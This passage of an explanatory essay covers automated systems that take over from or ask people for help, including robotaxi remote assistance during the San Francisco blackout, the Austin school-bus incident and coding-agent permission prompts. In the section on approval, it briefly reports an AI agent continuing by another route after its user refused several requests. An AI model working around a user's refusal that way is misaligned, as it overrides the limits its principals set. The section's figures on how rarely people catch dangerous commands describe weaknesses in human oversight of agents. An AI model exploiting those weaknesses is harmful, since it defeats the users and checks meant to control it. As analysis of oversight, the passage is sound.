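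UN Regulation No. 171, which has covered such assistance systems since 2024, requires the car to give increasingly insistent warnings when the driver stops paying attention, and to act if the driver remains unavailable. Separate rules cover unanswered Level 3 requests. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, includes the car's response to an unresponsive driver in its assisted driving grade. A good grade shows that the function works on a test track, but not how many crashes such stops prevent on the road.

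Railways have used similar devices for much longer, and these simple checks can fail. In the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, the driver was incapacitated but the train's safety pedal did not trigger the brakes. Drivers can also learn to operate such a device without thinking, so it no longer proves they are alert. A sleeping driver's hand resting on the steering wheel could similarly satisfy a car's check, which is a good reason to add a camera that monitors the driver's eyes.

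### Comparing the takeovers

A takeover is easier to justify when waiting would be fatal, when the person can reverse it, and when a mistake does little harm. The systems differ on all three conditions.

| Takeover | Time available | How a healthy person can reverse it | Harm if it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS pulls up | About a second | Override it, or wait a few seconds | A spoiled manoeuvre, or a collision risk if another aircraft is close |
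| Autoland descends and lands | Seconds after a pressure loss, otherwise minutes | Press one button | A diversion, a closed runway and misinformed controllers |
| A car stops for its driver | Seconds | Steer or use the pedals | A slow or stationary car in traffic |
| An airliner wakes the resting pilot | Seconds to minutes | Send the pilot back to rest | Lost sleep, and a more tired crew later |

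The case for acting without consent is strongest for Auto GCAS, since a pilot with one second left cannot answer a question. Autoland usually has time to ask first. The argument for not asking after a pressure loss is that a pilot without oxygen may confidently give a wrong answer.

Being able to cancel helps less than it seems if the person does not know what the machine will do next. The King Air's pilots could have taken over with one button press, but they were in cloud over mountains with an unexplained fault, and leaving the system on looked safer. Garmin also notes that an aircraft may need maintenance after an automatic landing, so even a harmless mistake can create extra work.

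Takeover is most awkward in cars, because there is little time to act and a false alarm can stop a healthy driver's car in front of a lorry. The car therefore warns the driver first, and it can reasonably act sooner if it can reach the hard shoulder than if it can only stop in its lane.

Waking a pilot is the mildest of the four steps, and a false alarm only loses the pilot some sleep. But a pilot who has just woken is not yet fit to take control. If the monitor needs 90 seconds to detect a collapse and the other pilot needs 35 minutes to recover fully from sleep, the autopilot may have to fly for more than half an hour with nobody fit to supervise it. At 900 km/h, the aircraft would cover about 550 kilometres in that time.

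## What happens when machines ask for help more often than people can answer?

If the only pilot at an airliner's controls collapses, there is one other pilot to wake. A robotaxi company has a few dozen people to help thousands of cars, which works only while few cars need help at the same time. AI agents that write software can overwhelm a single person with hundreds of requests in one session. The rule for when to defer compares a machine's chance of error with the burden of asking a person, but it is applied to one question at a time. If other questions are already waiting, each new one also delays the rest.

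### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, people answer questions from automated vehicles at a distance but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

When a car requests help, a person advises it, but its software still controls what it does. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same arrangement for driverless lorries. A lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it should still be able to reach safety, for example by pulling off the motorway.

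Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. A car sends a request in an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently. Software passes the request to an available agent trained for that kind of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, and others are harder, such as how to get around an obstacle. The car checks any suggested path against its sensor data and can delay or reject it, for example if a cyclist is about to cross. The agent then returns to the pool and may next help a different car. Nobody watches a particular car between requests, and cars resolve most of their questions before an agent answers.

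Remote driving is different because a person controls the car's movement. Tesla told Markey that its operators can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo puts the median one-way network delay at 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That matters a lot to someone steering remotely but hardly at all to someone advising a stationary car. Agents need more time to read and answer the question, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That average comes from normal operation, when an agent is usually free.

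### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

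The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator with the city's record in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
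| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports to the city about stopped cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

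The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Emergency dispatchers had to wait for help too. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two and a half hours on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters and police, who were already busier than usual, moved some of the cars themselves.

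Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars in an interview with Fortune (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith puts more of the blame on the design. A Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without help. Smith argues that a car that instead pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not might be more accurately described as Level 3. On this view, a safe system must be able to wait safely for help, however many agents the company employs.

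Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there have more context and ask less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo would not say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

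Marking a blackout is a good remedy because one fact about the city resolves thousands of nearly identical requests, but it may not help in the next emergency. After an earthquake, for instance, the cars might need help with rubble or closed bridges, and the mobile network that carries their requests might also be down.

### Why the cars all ask at once

Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help, so the rates in this example are invented. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks once every 30 minutes on an ordinary day, the agents receive 100 requests a minute. That keeps 50 agents busy on average, and a car rarely has to wait.

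Suppose the power then fails in a city with 1,000 of the cars, and each of them starts requesting help every 5 minutes. Those cars send 200 requests a minute, while the 2,000 cars elsewhere still send about 67. People answer 140 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by about 127 a minute.

The backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If no car resolves its own question, the backlog levels off at about 940 cars, each waiting nearly seven minutes. Over half of the cars in the dark city are then standing still. About 365 of the waiting cars are in cities with working traffic lights, because those cities share agents with the dark one.

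The cars run the same software, and in a blackout they all meet the same problem at the same time. Records from ordinary days would give little warning of the resulting surge in requests. If the cars ask independently of one another, the number of requests usually stays within 20 of the average of 100 and exceeds 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000. A manager who planned from these records would see no need for more agents.

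Stopped cars also create more work. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to help particular cars first to clear a junction. This is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He also suspects that companies don't sort and assign requests well enough, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone would.

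Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines that one person can serve the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a machine works alone ÷ time a person spends on each request) + 1

The added 1 is the machine that the person is helping at that moment. A car that drives alone for 29.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help gives a fan-out of 60. If it drives alone for only 4.5 minutes, the fan-out is 10. Seventy agents could therefore serve 4,200 cars on the ordinary day in the example, but only 700 if every car kept reaching dark traffic lights. Fan-out also falls from 60 to about 40 if tiredness raises the agents' time per request from 30 to 45 seconds. The formula assumes that requests for help don't overlap, so the practical limit is lower.

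### The school bus in Austin

A prompt answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board describes what followed in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

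The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past a school bus. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The safety board has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer, but the question was unclear. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could answer either. It also left out what the car would do next. A clearer version would be: "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out? If you answer no, the car will drive past."

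A person can answer such a question reliably only if the pictures show the relevant detail and the person has time to look at it. An agent who cannot see the lights also needs a way to say so, such as an "I can't tell" button. The car could then keep waiting or ask someone else.

Should the car have overruled the agent? Suppose its own sensors make it 90% sure that the bus is loading children, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still:

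(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

That risk is far too high when the alternative is to wait a little longer. A second "No" from an independent agent would reduce it to about 0.4%, although two agents looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

A car can require more evidence for an answer that lets it do something dangerous than for one that tells it to wait, though it would have no reason to ask if it ignored every answer it disagreed with. At a dark traffic light with a clear view, one confirmation may be enough. Beside a school bus, the car should have stayed where it was or asked again. Second opinions use up agents' time, however, which is scarcest in an emergency.

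Waymo says its cars can refuse bad advice, and it describes a check that rejects a suggested path if it is unsafe. That check may not cover this case. The road past the bus may have been physically clear, so the check might have found nothing wrong. The agent had given the car false information, which the car could not easily test because it had asked the agent about that very point.

The agent's mistake is part of a larger problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software defect that could make them pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. It said it had finished installing the fix by mid-November, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026, the road-safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out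 why.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote assistance. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. Waymo was the only one with agents abroad. About half of its remote assistance staff work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one.

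Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The office also asks whether the agent there had an American licence or saw outdated pictures. Distance probably doesn't explain what happened, since the agent was in Michigan and the bus's signals stayed on. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation.

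The refusal to disclose request rates is more serious than the differences in network delay. A quarter-second delay is a small part of an exchange that takes several seconds, while a backlog of requests can add minutes. Without the request rate and the time per answer, nobody outside a company can check whether it has enough agents. Waymo told Markey that these numbers are trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and that requests per mile have fallen. These are fair points about an ordinary day, but they do not show what happens at the busiest hour.

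### AI agents that ask for permission

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Its user receives two kinds of question. Permission prompts come from the software around the model, which blocks certain commands until the user approves them. Clarifying questions come from the model itself when it is uncertain what to do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the company's own agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) or ask for missing passwords or access (12%).

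This suggests that the agent has some ability to tell when a task is hard. As Anthropic acknowledges, it does not show that the agent stops at the right moments. In addition, another model did the sorting because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work if they are watching, but an interruption often comes after the agent has acted.

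Developers have good reason to check an agent's actions as well as its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that these actions may leave no trace in the finished program, so a careful code review would miss them. Researchers do not yet know whether developers who review code closely also closely check the commands they approve.

### When approval becomes automatic

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired a research company to run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Anthropic also tested "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each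 action and blocks risky ones, on the same commands.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| People, all sessions | 13.6% |
| People, early in a session | about 17% |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Automatic check | 89% |

People did badly from the start and got worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

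But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also sells the product, and it does not report how many safe commands the automatic check blocked in this experiment, even though a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not make them safe, but points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

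*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a real decision. For example, an agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

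A high approval rate is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusals can be unclear too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A developer's "no" may mean "not with this command" or "do not do this at all", and the prompt should let them say which.

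### Shortening the queue

The blackout example shows how much different remedies would help. In each row, the 2,000 cars elsewhere still send 67 requests a minute.

| Change | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 140 | Backlog grows by 127 a minute |
| Cars in the dark city ask half as often | 167 | 140 | Backlog grows by 27 a minute |
| One answer serves three cars at the same junction | 133 | 140 | Agents keep up |
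| Each answer takes 15 seconds instead of 30 | 267 | 280 | Agents barely keep up |
| The company has 140 agents | 267 | 280 | Agents barely keep up |
| Only 350 cars remain in the dark city | 137 | 140 | Agents barely keep up |

A machine should not ask about things it can safely settle by itself. For a coding agent, one option is a sandbox, which isolates its tools so that they can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Another option is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, these made up about 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface. At that rate, a session with 500 actions would produce about four prompts, if the software could reliably identify the irreversible actions.

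Machines could ask better questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but people clearly give plans more thought. A prompt to approve a single command could also describe the command's effect, such as "This deletes 200 files that have no backup."

**Batching** lets one decision cover many cases. A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step, and one answer about a junction could serve every car waiting there. But a single mistake can then affect every case. If the agent in Austin had answered for a group of cars, all of them might have passed the bus.

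Answering the most urgent requests first can get help to a car blocking an ambulance before one with a dirty seat, though it does not shorten the queue. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a version for submarine crews who review security alerts. When the crew is busy, the system handles more of the minor alerts itself and passes on only the most serious. It estimates how busy they are from the submarine's depth, nearby vessels and manoeuvres, so nobody has to wear sensors. To keep the crew from trusting it blindly, the system records every alert it hides and regularly makes them review a sample. Nobody has yet tested whether these estimates predict how well people review alerts.

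**Safe waiting.** The harm from a slow answer depends on where the machine waits. A coding agent that pauses before deleting a file usually loses only time, and it can do other work while it waits. A car can also wait at the kerb with little harm, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic. Cars should therefore look for a place to stop before they need an answer, though this is hardest when traffic is already jammed.

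Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis. These reductions have to come early. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, and reports of stopped cars peaked after that. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them in exercises with the city.

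Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to an October 2026 headline in Claims Journal. At 43 cars per agent, it would need about 465 agents, who could answer 930 requests a minute at the speed in the example. If the dark city still had only 1,000 of the cars, the whole fleet would send about 833 requests a minute, which the agents could handle. If that city's fleet had grown in proportion, to about 6,700 cars, the whole fleet would send nearly 1,800 requests a minute, about twice as many as the agents could answer. The number of cars that one event can affect is therefore a better basis for a limit than the size of the whole fleet.
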